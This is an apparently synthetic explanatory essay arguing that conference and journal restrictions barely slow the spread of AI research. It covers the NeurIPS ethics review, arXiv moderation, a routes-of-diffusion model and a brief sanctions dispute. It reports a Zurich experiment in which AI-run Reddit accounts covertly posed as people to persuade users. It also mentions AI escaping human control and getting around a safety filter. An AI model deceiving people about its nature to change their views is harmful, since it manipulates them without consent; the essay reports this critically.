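# Why Restrictions on Academic Publication Do Not Stop AI Research Results from Spreading

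## How academic venues restrict research and how AI results spread

Academic conferences and journals sometimes refuse to publish research they judge harmful, including research in artificial intelligence. In 2021 the chairs of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, rejected one submission on ethical grounds because the changes it needed were too hard to finish before the deadline for final versions (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*). The chairs did not name the paper, so it is unclear whether it appeared elsewhere, but their decision did not stop its authors from posting it to arXiv, a free online archive where machine learning researchers routinely share their work. Papers submitted to arXiv by 14:00 US Eastern time, Monday to Thursday, go public at 20:00 the same day unless moderation delays them (arXiv, *Availability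 of submissions*), so a paper rejected in the morning can be public that evening.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. In peer review, other researchers read a submission and advise on whether to accept it. An academic venue is a conference or journal that selects papers by peer review and publishes them, and a venue restriction is a rule by which it refuses, delays or sets conditions on publishing research. Arguments about venue restrictions in AI are mostly about diffusion, the spread of a result from those who found it to others who can use it. Venue restrictions are only loosely linked to diffusion, and how loosely depends on what the venue controls.

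### What a venue controls

A venue firmly controls only whether a paper appears under its name. Most of its power comes from the fact that academic jobs and promotions depend heavily on papers at well-known conferences. A venue can therefore ask researchers to add a discussion of misuse, use a different dataset, or warn the maker of a vulnerable product before the paper comes out. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) also reserves the right to respond to breaches of its code of ethics by revoking a paper's published status, passing the authors' names to sister conferences, and informing their home institutions.

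These restrictions work on people with an academic career to protect. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed twenty computer security researchers about ethics rules at their conferences. Two of them largely dismissed the usual objection that authors will take a refused paper elsewhere, because such publications have "basically no impact" and do nothing for a career. This is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't resolve the concern about harm, because somebody who wants to misuse a method doesn't care how prestigious the venue was where they found it. Another interviewee had seen one leading security conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and a different one accept it. This is an example of displacement, the movement of restricted work to a route that the restriction does not cover, and in this case the paper moved between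 two leading conferences.

A venue also can't control whether research gets done, because reviewers see a paper only after the experiments are over, as several of the same interviewees complained. They distinguished harm done during research, such as putting participants under excessive stress, from harm that follows publication, such as the disclosure of an unknown security flaw. Rejection comes too late to protect the participants. In a hypothetical from *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), a program committee, the group that decides on submissions, likes a paper except for one section, which reports research that nobody should have carried out. If the committee accepts the paper on condition that the section is removed, other researchers get the good part without seeing the bad example, but the authors learn that they can do such research as long as they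 don't publish it.

Venues also do not control whether a paper is posted online, partly by their own choice. NeurIPS does not reject papers for already being online, so a result may have circulated for weeks before any reviewer could object. After a rejection, authors have two weeks in which they can choose to make the paper public on OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's reviewing. The paper is then labeled "rejected". Restricting a paper also works against a venue's usual purpose, which is to spread results. The NeurIPS handbook lets chairs refuse a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality" in extreme cases, but it also requires authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their work, which can mean code, data and the model itself.

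Once a paper is public, whether through the venue or elsewhere, the venue has no relationship with the people who read it and build it into a product.

### The routes a result can take

Many of those people work for commercial developers, meaning companies that build AI models to sell or to use themselves, whether or not they publish research. Commercial developers produce much of the field's most influential work, and most of the routes described below involve them.

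- Preprint: the authors upload a paper to a public archive, and anyone can read it from the moment the archive announces it.
- Company report or product: a developer describes a system on its own website, or just sells it, and rivals learn from the description or from the system's behaviour what is possible.
- Open-weight release: a developer puts a model's trained parameters (its "weights") online, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and adapt it.
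- Code: researchers post their programs in a public repository, where others can run them without working out the details that the paper left vague.
- Staff who move: engineers who change employers take along what they remember, including which approaches failed.
- Distillation: a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without ever seeing the stronger model's parameters.
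- Independent rediscovery: a second group reaches the result without access to the first group's work, often because both started from the same literature with similar equipment.

Of these, preprints are the most like formal publication, and they are also screened. Volunteer moderators check submissions to arXiv, which has recently tightened its rules. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a cap on how many papers one person may submit, as a temporary response to a surge in AI-assisted writing. 404 Media reported a one-year ban for authors who leave plain evidence that they never checked a chatbot's output, such as references to papers that do not exist. According to The Decoder, arXiv now takes computer science review articles and position papers only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, but ordinary research papers are exempt.

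These rules address quality and volume, so a careful, original paper passes all of them even if it is dangerous. arXiv can decline any submission, so in principle its moderators could screen for harm. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) described preprint archives as a "work in progress" on these questions, with less oversight than conferences and journals. But an author whom arXiv turned away could still post the paper on a personal website. If arXiv announced a harmful paper by mistake, removing it would be hard, because arXiv treats announced papers as part of the permanent record and considers removal requests only where the submitter had no legal right to license the work.

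Independent rediscovery makes a result hard to contain because it can happen even if the first group discloses nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, gave this as a standard reason for doubting restricted release, since another group will probably develop and release a technology anyway if enough people want it. They also gave the counterargument that a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time, as they do in computer security when a researcher tells a company about a flaw some weeks before making it public.

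### Idea, method, code and model

The word "result" covers several kinds of findings, and some are harder to keep secret than others. Suppose a laboratory finds that training a model on a certain kind of machine-written exercise makes it much better at spotting flaws in software.

The idea that such exercises work fits in one sentence and is close to impossible to withhold for long. People mention it in talks or over dinner, and even a product launch can give much of it away, since a rival who sees that it can be done knows where to direct effort.

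The written method covers how to generate the exercises, which ones to discard, how many to use, and at what stage of training to use them. A laboratory can leave these details unpublished, and a rival who has only the idea then has to work them out by trial and error, which takes time and computing power. The details can still leak through people, because everyone who worked on the project knows them at least roughly, and some of them will change jobs.

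Code is easier to withhold than ideas because it is stored in files and few people memorize it. But a competent reader with a full description of the method can usually rewrite the code, so withholding it has a limited effect.

The trained model is the easiest to withhold. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which its owner can keep on company servers while customers use the model through an API, a connection over which their software sends questions and receives answers. Distillation, which means training another model on those answers, weakens this protection because the new model can learn part of what the first one does. And if the owner releases the parameters or a thief copies them, nobody can take them back.

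The bare idea behind an AI result is useful mainly to experts with a lot of hardware, while the finished model works even for someone who doesn't know how it was made. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat the skills and resources needed to deploy a capability as one of the main factors in how likely it is to do serious harm. They also point out that withholding is already normal, since few laboratories publish complete running systems and papers often leave out the model, the data or the source code, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. A developer can publish the idea now and the code next year, or give the model to selected testers first. Publishing in steps like this, with the most capable version held back at first, is called staged release.

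Academic venues deal mainly in written methods, which are hard to contain. They can also set conditions on models, as NeurIPS does when it asks authors whose models carry a high risk of misuse to release them with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. That request affects only people who want their paper accepted. Venue restrictions seem to work best when the danger lies in one specific detail that readers could not easily work out for themselves, and when a short delay is enough to fix the problem, as with an unpatched security flaw. Cranor and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be right to withhold certain results until someone has dealt with the problem they expose. Restrictions are much less suited to a general technique for making models more capable, because there is no patch to wait for.

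### What a rule can attach to

Any rule meant to limit the harmful spread of research needs an event or fact that triggers it. In the AI debate, the three candidates are the publication, the organisation and the activity.

Every venue restriction applies only when somebody publishes a result, because a conference has authority only over its own proceedings. In the example of the software exercises, the restriction applies if the laboratory submits a paper, but not if it sells the improved model without submitting one.

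Some rules apply to organisations because of who they are. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a rule can reach a company's internal work even if the company never writes it up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses several ways to decide which companies to cover, including the cost of the computing power behind a model, the model's scores on tests (of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, for example) and its number of commercial users. Wherever the threshold is set, a small team below it can have the same idea about exercises and have no obligations under the rule.

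A rule attached to an activity applies to anyone who does a certain thing, such as training a very large model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines rules that require a developer to get permission before training a model, releasing its weights or offering access to it through an API. The European Union's AI Act is milder and places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Big training runs are hard to hide because they use so much computing power and energy, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can track those resources to see which companies are scaling up. If developers find ways to improve their models with less computing power, regulators will learn less from tracking chips and electricity. Activity rules also don't restrict publication of the method, so a laboratory that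 trains no large models could legally publish its full recipe.

These types of rule overlap in practice. A threshold on training computation regulates an activity, but in effect it applies to only a handful of companies. Universities can use activity rules too. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that AI might borrow from medical research, where review boards assess a proposal before the study begins. That would at least address the complaint that conferences review a project only after it is finished. They admit that advance review is harder in AI because so much of the work aims at general abilities that people can put to almost any use.

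None of the three does much about independent rediscovery in a country where the rule has no force.

The main positions in the debate differ mostly over what should trigger a restriction. Supporters of venue rules want publication to be the trigger, because they think conferences and journals still shape what researchers regard as acceptable work. Sceptics of these rules often share the worry about misuse, but they expect research to move elsewhere, which would undo most of the benefit and leave academics with the burden. Others want the law to place duties on commercial developers, based on either the company itself or what it trains and releases. Advocates of open publication would leave research unrestricted and work on defences, so that dangerous results do less damage when they get out.

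## The case for restricting research at conferences and journals

Supporters of venue restrictions point out that researchers already submit their work to colleagues who can reject it. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) urged their field to "leverage the gatekeeping functionality of the peer review process" against the harm that computing does. They belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the professional society ACM, and first published the proposal as a blog post in 2018. They complained that computer scientists write only about benefits in their papers, grant applications and press releases, and compared this to medical researchers describing a treatment without mentioning its side effects.

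Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Suppose someone seeks public money to build robots that look after older people at home. The application would normally mention lower costs and less tedious work. Under the proposed rule, the applicant would also have to discuss the million or more Americans who work in home health care, and reviewers would reject an application that ignored them. Hecht and colleagues conceded that nobody can predict every use of a technology, but authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. They expected some authors to paste in stock phrases, but thought even those would be better than silence.

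The proposal behind the best-known conference rules in AI puts a condition on publishing but does not ask conferences to block harmful papers. It recommends that reviewers be very critical of grant proposals likely to do more harm than good, because taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. Under the proposal, a conference would still publish a finished paper with the same problem, but the author's employers would treat a habit of harmful research as they treat plagiarism, as a reason to refuse a job, tenure or a promotion.

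Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, was more willing to keep results from the public. Forbidden knowledge is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share, and Hagendorff focused on the kind that does harm when it becomes available. Examples include software for detecting people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces, and Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. The makers of Pluribus published only an outline of its steps because they thought the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits. Hagendorff suggested that journal editors could reject work like this, or publish it late or in stages while others check how it could be misused. Polls showed that most researchers did not want editors to reject papers over their social acceptability, but Hagendorff didn't think this ruled the idea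 out.

Hagendorff answered the objection that another group will do the work anyway by saying that other groups only "might do it with a certain likelihood", and that restraint can spread by example, as other moral behaviour does. It is fair to say that rediscovery is never certain, but this answer is weaker when rediscovery is likely, as it presumably is when dozens of groups are working on a topic. Hagendorff also admitted that editors cannot control company research or preprints.

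The most detailed plan is *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), by the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. It makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it took, and should make discussing consequences a normal part of research. Laboratory leaders should review those consequences early and praise staff who find problems. Conferences and journals should judge papers partly on whether they address possible consequences, and should set up a separate process for handling risky papers.

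Ordinary reviewers would judge only whether the authors had thought seriously about consequences, much as they judge whether the authors know the earlier literature. A panel from several disciplines would then take the papers that pose a significant risk and look for a way to publish them in some form, by removing a passage, releasing the work in stages, or sharing the code only with vetted people. The Partnership on AI also warned that the panel should not rely on the authors' own list of risks, because authors would soon learn to leave out the worst ones. It lists factors that might put research at higher risk, including whether the work makes an activity vastly more scalable, enables the impersonation of humans, or represents a paradigm shift.

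### Why supporters choose venues

Supporters rely on the influence that conferences and journals have over academic careers, which extends partly into companies. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane noted that advertisements for AI research jobs often ask for papers at the big conferences and that corporate laboratories sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions. A company scientist who wants to be able to change jobs therefore has a reason to follow a conference's rules even if the employer doesn't care about them.

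Supporters also hope that authors will take the habits they learn at conferences back to their employers. Many people could do this, since some academics also work for technology companies and many authors and reviewers come from corporate laboratories. It is harder to say whether they do. Shevlane allowed that ethics review might gradually change how researchers think about risk, but did not try to measure any change.

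Conferences and journals can also set rules without legislation. Hecht and colleagues told reviewers that in many communities they could start with the next paper in their pile. Laws take longer, and Hagendorff worried that laws about technologies whose harms are hard to foresee could stop promising work early. Conferences can also quickly drop a rule that works badly, which a legislature would struggle to do. NeurIPS required a separate statement on societal impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist a year later.

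Conferences and journals can also reward researchers for withholding dangerous details, because publication earns academic credit. The Partnership on AI described a researcher who keeps a discovery private for fear of misuse and gets no recognition, because the only way to register the insight is to publish it in full. It also imagined a team that withholds its training data for safety reasons and has its paper rejected by a conference that requires all data to be public. A conference could solve both problems by accepting papers with the dangerous parts left out. This seems a better argument for venue restrictions than the threat of rejection, because it offers careful authors academic credit, which no law or company policy can give them. Conferences would have to relax their reproducibility requirements, at least for these papers.

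### What researchers thought of review before publication

Supporters can point to some backing among the researchers the rules would bind. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 researchers they emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. They asked whether machine learning institutions should practise prepublication review, which checks a result for possible harm before it is made public. Of the roughly 370 people who answered, 20% strongly agreed, 39% somewhat agreed and 33% disagreed.

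That 59% is weaker support for venue restrictions than it looks. The question was about "research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities)", so a respondent could agree and still oppose review by conferences. It also defined review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious discussions about the ethics of publishing, which is much weaker than a power to block publication. The survey took place before NeurIPS first asked for impact statements, so respondents were judging an idea that few of them had tried.

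Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share each part of their work. Most respondents (84%) said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly on these questions, which fits the idea that the two groups share norms but doesn't show that conferences created them. Industry researchers may also be underrepresented, because respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia and because the survey reached only people who publish at these conferences. The answers suggest that researchers would resist limits on written methods, which are what conferences mostly handle, and would accept limits on models more easily.

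### How ethics review worked at NeurIPS

NeurIPS introduced the best-known version of the idea in 2020. People on Twitter had attacked several papers published at the 2019 conference, including one about a system that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. One of the 2020 organisers told Shevlane that the outgoing committee had passed this on as a problem to deal with. A colleague then showed the new program chairs the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, which "made a lot of sense" to them.

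Authors that year had to add a broader impact statement, a section at the end of the paper on its possible good and bad effects on society. The section did not count towards the page limit, and very theoretical papers could state that it did not apply. Technical reviewers, or the area chair who oversaw the reviewing of a group of papers, could flag a paper as raising ethical concerns. If a flagged paper also had strong technical reviews, the organisers sent it to separate ethics reviewers, whose opinions informed the decision to accept or reject. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted the organisers as saying that they had invited 22 ethics reviewers, with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. A poor impact statement could not get a paper rejected, but a thoughtful one could help a paper get accepted if it had otherwise worried the reviewers.

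Thirteen papers reached ethics review in 2020, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year.

The organisers expanded the system in 2021. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers whether or not those papers were likely to get in. Authors no longer had to write a separate section, but they reported on a checklist whether they had discussed possible negative effects. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make changes and rejected one on ethical grounds. The conference rejected nearly 7,000 for academic reasons that year. In 2022 reviewers flagged 474 papers, or 4.37% of submissions. NeurIPS reported confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions, and in four of these the issues were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. In 2023, the year it published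 a code of ethics, NeurIPS counted 502 flagged papers, or 3.77%.

Other conferences adopted parts of the model. According to Shevlane, by 2022 the large conferences on language processing, including ACL and NAACL, asked for some kind of impact statement and ran ethics reviews. ICLR, a general machine learning conference, encouraged authors to write an ethics statement and let reviewers flag papers. ICML expected authors to point out the risks of their work.

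A few rejections a year don't show whether the system works. The Partnership on AI expected venues to withhold papers only rarely if research teams dealt with risks in advance, so a low count could mean that authors had reduced the risks beforehand or that nobody was looking for dangerous papers. The changes that ethics reviewers requested are better evidence. One 2021 paper described a method for identifying people by how they play chess, and suggested that it might also work on other traces of personal style, such as writing. The program chairs thought the authors had not dealt with the ethics of identifying people and asked for a revision. The authors added a section arguing that it is useful to study such methods in a harmless setting before someone develops them for a riskier one, and the chairs accepted the paper with the method still in it.

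Another paper that year proposed a way to steer the text language models write. An ethics reviewer objected that the authors were too optimistic and had not acknowledged how complex it is to reduce the risks of such systems. The authors copied the reviewer's wording into the paper, and the conference accepted it.

### Shevlane's four objections

Shevlane concluded that the NeurIPS system did little to control the spread of dangerous technology and gave four reasons, all of which come from building the system on ordinary peer review.

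A single paper is usually the wrong thing to assess. Social scientists study how television affected politics, not the effect of each small invention that went into a television. Machine learning also advances through many small contributions. Backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a neural network during training, comes from a 1986 paper, but its importance became clear only once researchers could combine it with other techniques and far more computing power. Fewer than a fifth of the papers at NeurIPS in 2019 were in the applications category, and the conference's 2020 rules exempted work too general to have a foreseeable use, which included much of its most important research.

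The focus on single papers can also lead researchers to leave out larger worries. A 2022 submission to ICLR stated that its work was relevant to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that such AI might escape human control. After a reviewer asked for the implications of the specific paper, the authors replaced the passage with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact.

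The Partnership on AI said that authors should discuss only what their own paper adds, at a length that matches the size of the advance. This works for a paper that makes face recognition noticeably better, but not for a capability that builds up over hundreds of papers, because each author can truthfully say that their own step was small.

Shevlane's next objection is that peer review rewards bland statements. One academic, whom Shevlane calls KHAL, said that authors avoid anything that might annoy a reviewer, and so "limit themselves to the really uncontroversial things like climate change and unemployment". Other interviewees suspected that company lawyers and press teams checked industry researchers' statements, since a frank one could make headlines. Separating the risk panel from ordinary reviewing, as the Partnership on AI recommended, would remove some of this pressure. But ordinary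 reviewers would still grade the authors' discussion, so authors would still have an incentive to write something safe.

Accepting or rejecting papers is also too blunt a tool to use often. If the conference rejected every paper whose expected effects were harmful, it might have to refuse a large share of its programme, and Shevlane thought researchers would not accept that. The problem is worse for people who worry mainly about rapid progress in AI capabilities. When Shevlane asked a safety researcher with this view whether the most dangerous papers would often be the best ones, those that win awards and many citations, the researcher said, "Yeah, roughly something like that."

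In 2020, the system's first year, NeurIPS gave a Best Paper award to the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. OpenAI had delayed the preprint because it feared the paper would speed up AI capabilities without doing the same for safety. Critics worried about bias in the model, and both they and OpenAI worried about misuse. A supporter of venue restrictions could call this a good outcome, since OpenAI published the paper but kept the model behind an API, which is close to the partial release that the Partnership on AI had in mind. But OpenAI made that choice on its own, partly for commercial reasons.

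Conditional acceptance should give chairs an option between accepting a paper as it is and rejecting it. They could in principle require authors to remove a key detail or hold back code. In the cases Shevlane describes, though, chairs and ethics reviewers asked authors to change what they said about their work and to give more details on how they had done it.

Shevlane's remaining objection is that researchers and the people who apply their research are usually in different organisations. An author does not know who is reading the paper or what they are building, and cannot stop them. Ethics reviewers can at most ask for a warning, as they did for a paper on reconstructing full medical scans from quick ones. The program chair told the authors to add that nobody should use the method on patients without further study by medical professionals, but hospitals and companies are not obliged to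 follow this advice. By contrast, OpenAI could see what its customers were building with GPT-3 and refuse an application.

Shevlane thinks these limits changed what ethics reviewers paid attention to. Reviewers can easily check how researchers treated their subjects, and omissions are easy to fix. One group submitted recordings of people's brain activity, made with a headband, for training AI to estimate mental workload. The volunteers had consented and the data was anonymous, but the ethics review still focused on data protection rather than on what employers or governments might do with headbands that read mental effort.

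### Ethics review as education

The organisers did not accept that they had failed, because they had not set out to block dangerous work. Bengio and colleagues, who ran the process in 2021, wrote in a passage that Shevlane quotes that ethics reviews were "meant to be educational, not prohibitive". They had flagged papers reviewed even when they had no chance of acceptance, since rejected authors can also learn from the comments. By this standard, it was a success that eight of the nine most troubling papers were accepted after revision.

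The aim is reasonable and modest. Shevlane quotes reactions from another survey, of researchers who had to write the 2020 statements, and they suggest that the lesson reached only some of them. One respondent called the requirement "one more burden" on overworked researchers, and another said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued it because it forced them to think about the impact of their work.

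Those who defend restrictions as a way to educate researchers also have to give up most of the claim that venues can keep a harmful result from spreading. To prevent that spread, venues would need something closer to the Partnership on AI's separate risk panel, with the authority to remove a detail or delay a paper, and reviewers would have to be persuaded to use that authority on work they admire. Under the system NeurIPS ran, researchers usually published a risky paper with a better discussion of its risks, and the main thing they could do differently was choose another project next time.

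## The case that restrictions at academic venues miss most of the spread

Suppose a large conference did set up a risk panel with real authority, and the panel refused a paper because its method would make AI systems better at something dangerous. Sceptics of venue restrictions expect the method to spread almost as fast as it would have anyway, even if they agree with the panel about the danger. Their argument has four premises:

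1. An AI result can reach the people who would use it by several routes.
2. A venue restriction closes only one of those routes.
3. Authors whom a venue restricts can switch to another route.
4. Many people who produce AI results, especially in companies, never used the venue route, so the restriction does not affect them.

If all four premises are true, a venue's refusal does little to slow the spread unless the venue was the main route. The premises don't establish whether it was, because that depends on how much important work conferences and journals carry.

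Premise 1 fails for some narrow results. If a university group finds a way around one particular safety filter while nobody else is looking for it, the result can spread only through the routes the group chooses. If its members agree not to share the result, it may well stay secret. The premise is much more likely to hold for a general training method that dozens of groups are trying to find.

Supporters who think conference rules change researchers' habits dispute premise 2. They expect an author who deletes a dangerous passage for the conference to delete it from the preprint too, and to take more care with later papers. This seems plausible for authors the reviewers persuaded, but less so for authors who deleted the passage only to get the paper accepted. NeurIPS also lets authors post papers before review, so the full version may already be public.

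Supporters of restrictions can argue against premise 4 that conferences influence company scientists' careers, but conferences do not influence whether the employer builds the method into a product.

### A model of the routes

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a result can become widely available in four ways, each with its own monthly rate: 0.1 through the venue, 0.5 through a preprint, 0.2 through a company release and 0.2 through independent rediscovery. A rate of 0.5 a month means that if the result isn't widely available yet, there is about a one in sixty chance on any given day that a preprint will make it so. If preprints were the only route, the average wait would be 1/0.5, or two months.

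If the routes are independent, so that what happens on one doesn't change the odds on the others, the average wait is 1 divided by the sum of their rates.

| Restriction | Combined monthly rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1 month |
| Venue closed | 0.9 | 1.1 months |
| Venue and preprints closed | 0.4 | 2.5 months |
| Every route except rediscovery cut by 90% | 0.28 | 3.6 months |
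| Every route except rediscovery closed | 0.2 | 5 months |

Closing only the venue delays the result by about three days, because the venue is the slowest of the four routes and one of the others would have come first nine times out of ten. Even that delay disappears if the authors post the refused paper online and the preprint rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 per month, which brings the average wait back to one month.

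The last row gives the longest average wait that any publication rule can produce in this model, which is five months, because other groups independently find the result at a rate of 0.2 a month. More generally, closing a slow route has little effect while a fast one stays open, and even if all routes are closed, other groups can still rediscover the result.

Real routes aren't independent, and accounting for this doesn't always help the sceptics' case. The venue and the preprint server usually carry the same paper by the same people, so a refusal by one can affect posting on the other. If a refusal shamed half of the authors who would have posted into keeping their papers offline, the preprint rate would fall to 0.25, and the average wait would be about a month and a half. Supporters hope for this effect when they talk about changing norms.

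Rediscovery also depends on publication, since groups often reach the same result because they have read the same papers. A ban that covered a whole line of research for years would slow everyone working on it. If the rediscovery rate fell to 0.1, the ceiling would rise to ten months. Refusing a single paper at a conference does not have this effect, because the related papers stay public.

One route of spread can speed up another. A product launch can prompt rivals to rediscover a method by showing them that it works, and news that a conference refused a paper as too dangerous might do the same.

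### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

In March 2026 NeurIPS briefly adopted a much broader restriction than any its ethics reviewers had imposed. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the handbook released on 23 March explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time. The foundation that runs the conference wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities. It linked to a US government database that included dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China.

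The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott and withdrew funding from Chinese scientists who had applied to attend. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quoted CAST's complaint that the move "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges". Some Chinese scientists declined invitations to help with reviewing.

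NeurIPS reversed the rule on 27 March, four days after publishing it. Baptista, reporting for Reuters that day, noted that the reversal came soon after the boycott. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said the tool it had linked to covered far more than the law required. Both accounts may be true, since the boycott could have alerted the organisers to a real mistake. Under its *Institutional Eligibility* policy, NeurIPS still refuses submissions from anyone on a narrower US list, the Specially Designated Nationals, and from their affiliates.

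This rule was about authors' employers, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous results. The wide version did match premise 2, because it covered only NeurIPS's own reviewing and publishing, and a Huawei researcher could still put the same paper online. But the anger it caused is a problem for sceptics. If researchers could switch routes without losing anything, they would have posted their papers elsewhere without complaint. They were angry because a NeurIPS paper helps a researcher's career a lot.

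But much of that worth comes from the people who assess researchers, and they can take it away. Despite the apology, CAST has stood by its decision not to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit, for fear of damaging their careers. National bodies, including CAST, have also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive. If they succeed, researchers whom NeurIPS turns away will be able to get peer review and career credit elsewhere, which strengthens premise 3. China had also overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS the year before. If NeurIPS drove those researchers away, it would lose its influence over them on every other subject too, including misuse.

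### The Zurich experiment and OpenAI's test

Two studies of how well AI can change people's minds used the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, but they became public in very different ways. Forum users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that shift their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts reply to 1,061 of these posts. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. To personalise some replies, a model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The team excluded posts that users had since deleted, which left 478 observations. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 18% of the personalised replies and 17% of the generic ones earned a delta, compared with 3% of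 human replies.

The researchers did not tell Reddit, its users or the moderators about the experiment. Their accounts posed as people including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). When the moderators found out and asked the university to block publication, it replied that this was outside its remit and that suppressing the study would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided themselves not to publish, a spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules.

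The team withheld its own paper under public pressure; no conference or journal had refused it. The case still shows how little withholding a paper can achieve once a draft is out. The team revoked access to its online copy, but Retraction Watch had downloaded one and linked to it, so anyone can read the design and the numbers.

While the Zurich accounts were still posting, OpenAI published a persuasion test of its own in its *o3-mini system card* (2025), a report on the new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI collected posts from r/ChangeMyView and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators scored the arguments from 1 to 5. Over 3,000 evaluations, they rated a model's reply above a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90% of the time.

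The Zurich score counts how often people on the forum conceded a point, while OpenAI's measures how convincing an argument looked to a third party. The studies differ more on consent. OpenAI never posted its replies to Reddit, so no user argued with a machine without knowing it. Its evaluators had agreed to judge arguments, although the people whose old posts it used may not have known about the study. The forum's moderators drew the same contrast, noting that OpenAI had worked from a downloaded copy of the forum's data.

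The Zurich team got into trouble over its method, and a university that copied OpenAI's design would probably have had none, so the comparison does not show that critics stopped a university from doing what a company was free to do. It supports premise 4 more modestly, because OpenAI put its findings in its own document and no academic venue had a say. Academic venues also had no say in April 2025, when OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company was moving persuasion out of its framework for tracking severe risks. OpenAI said that it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate models for their persuasive abilities.

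The general finding that AI can persuade people did not depend on the Zurich experiment. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) covered papers in *Science* and *Nature* in which chatbots shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. The researchers had told participants that they would be talking to AI. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran almost 19,000 conversations and found AI reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. These studies are not strictly independent rediscoveries, because the Zurich draft was public by then. But Hackenburg was working on the subject before the Reddit experiment began, and the Zurich team cited that work.

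Evidence on hidden persuasion is less alarming. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned some of 3,160 participants to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The Zurich numbers could still hold, since people on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, but Kalla's result suggests that the withheld paper didn't show how to secretly change people's politics.

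### A black market for rejected papers

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) describes the risk that venue restrictions will create a "black market" for research. Rejected authors would publicise their work in other ways, and the work might become more dangerous because it escaped mainstream criticism.

The institute's staff rejected this worry in the same report. Like two of the security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed, they argued that releasing work that a venue has rejected does little for its author's career. They added that a rejected paper usually gets little attention, while a published one gets press coverage and a seal of approval that discourages outsiders from questioning it. They thought underground research was very unlikely to be a big enough risk to justify keeping standards loose.

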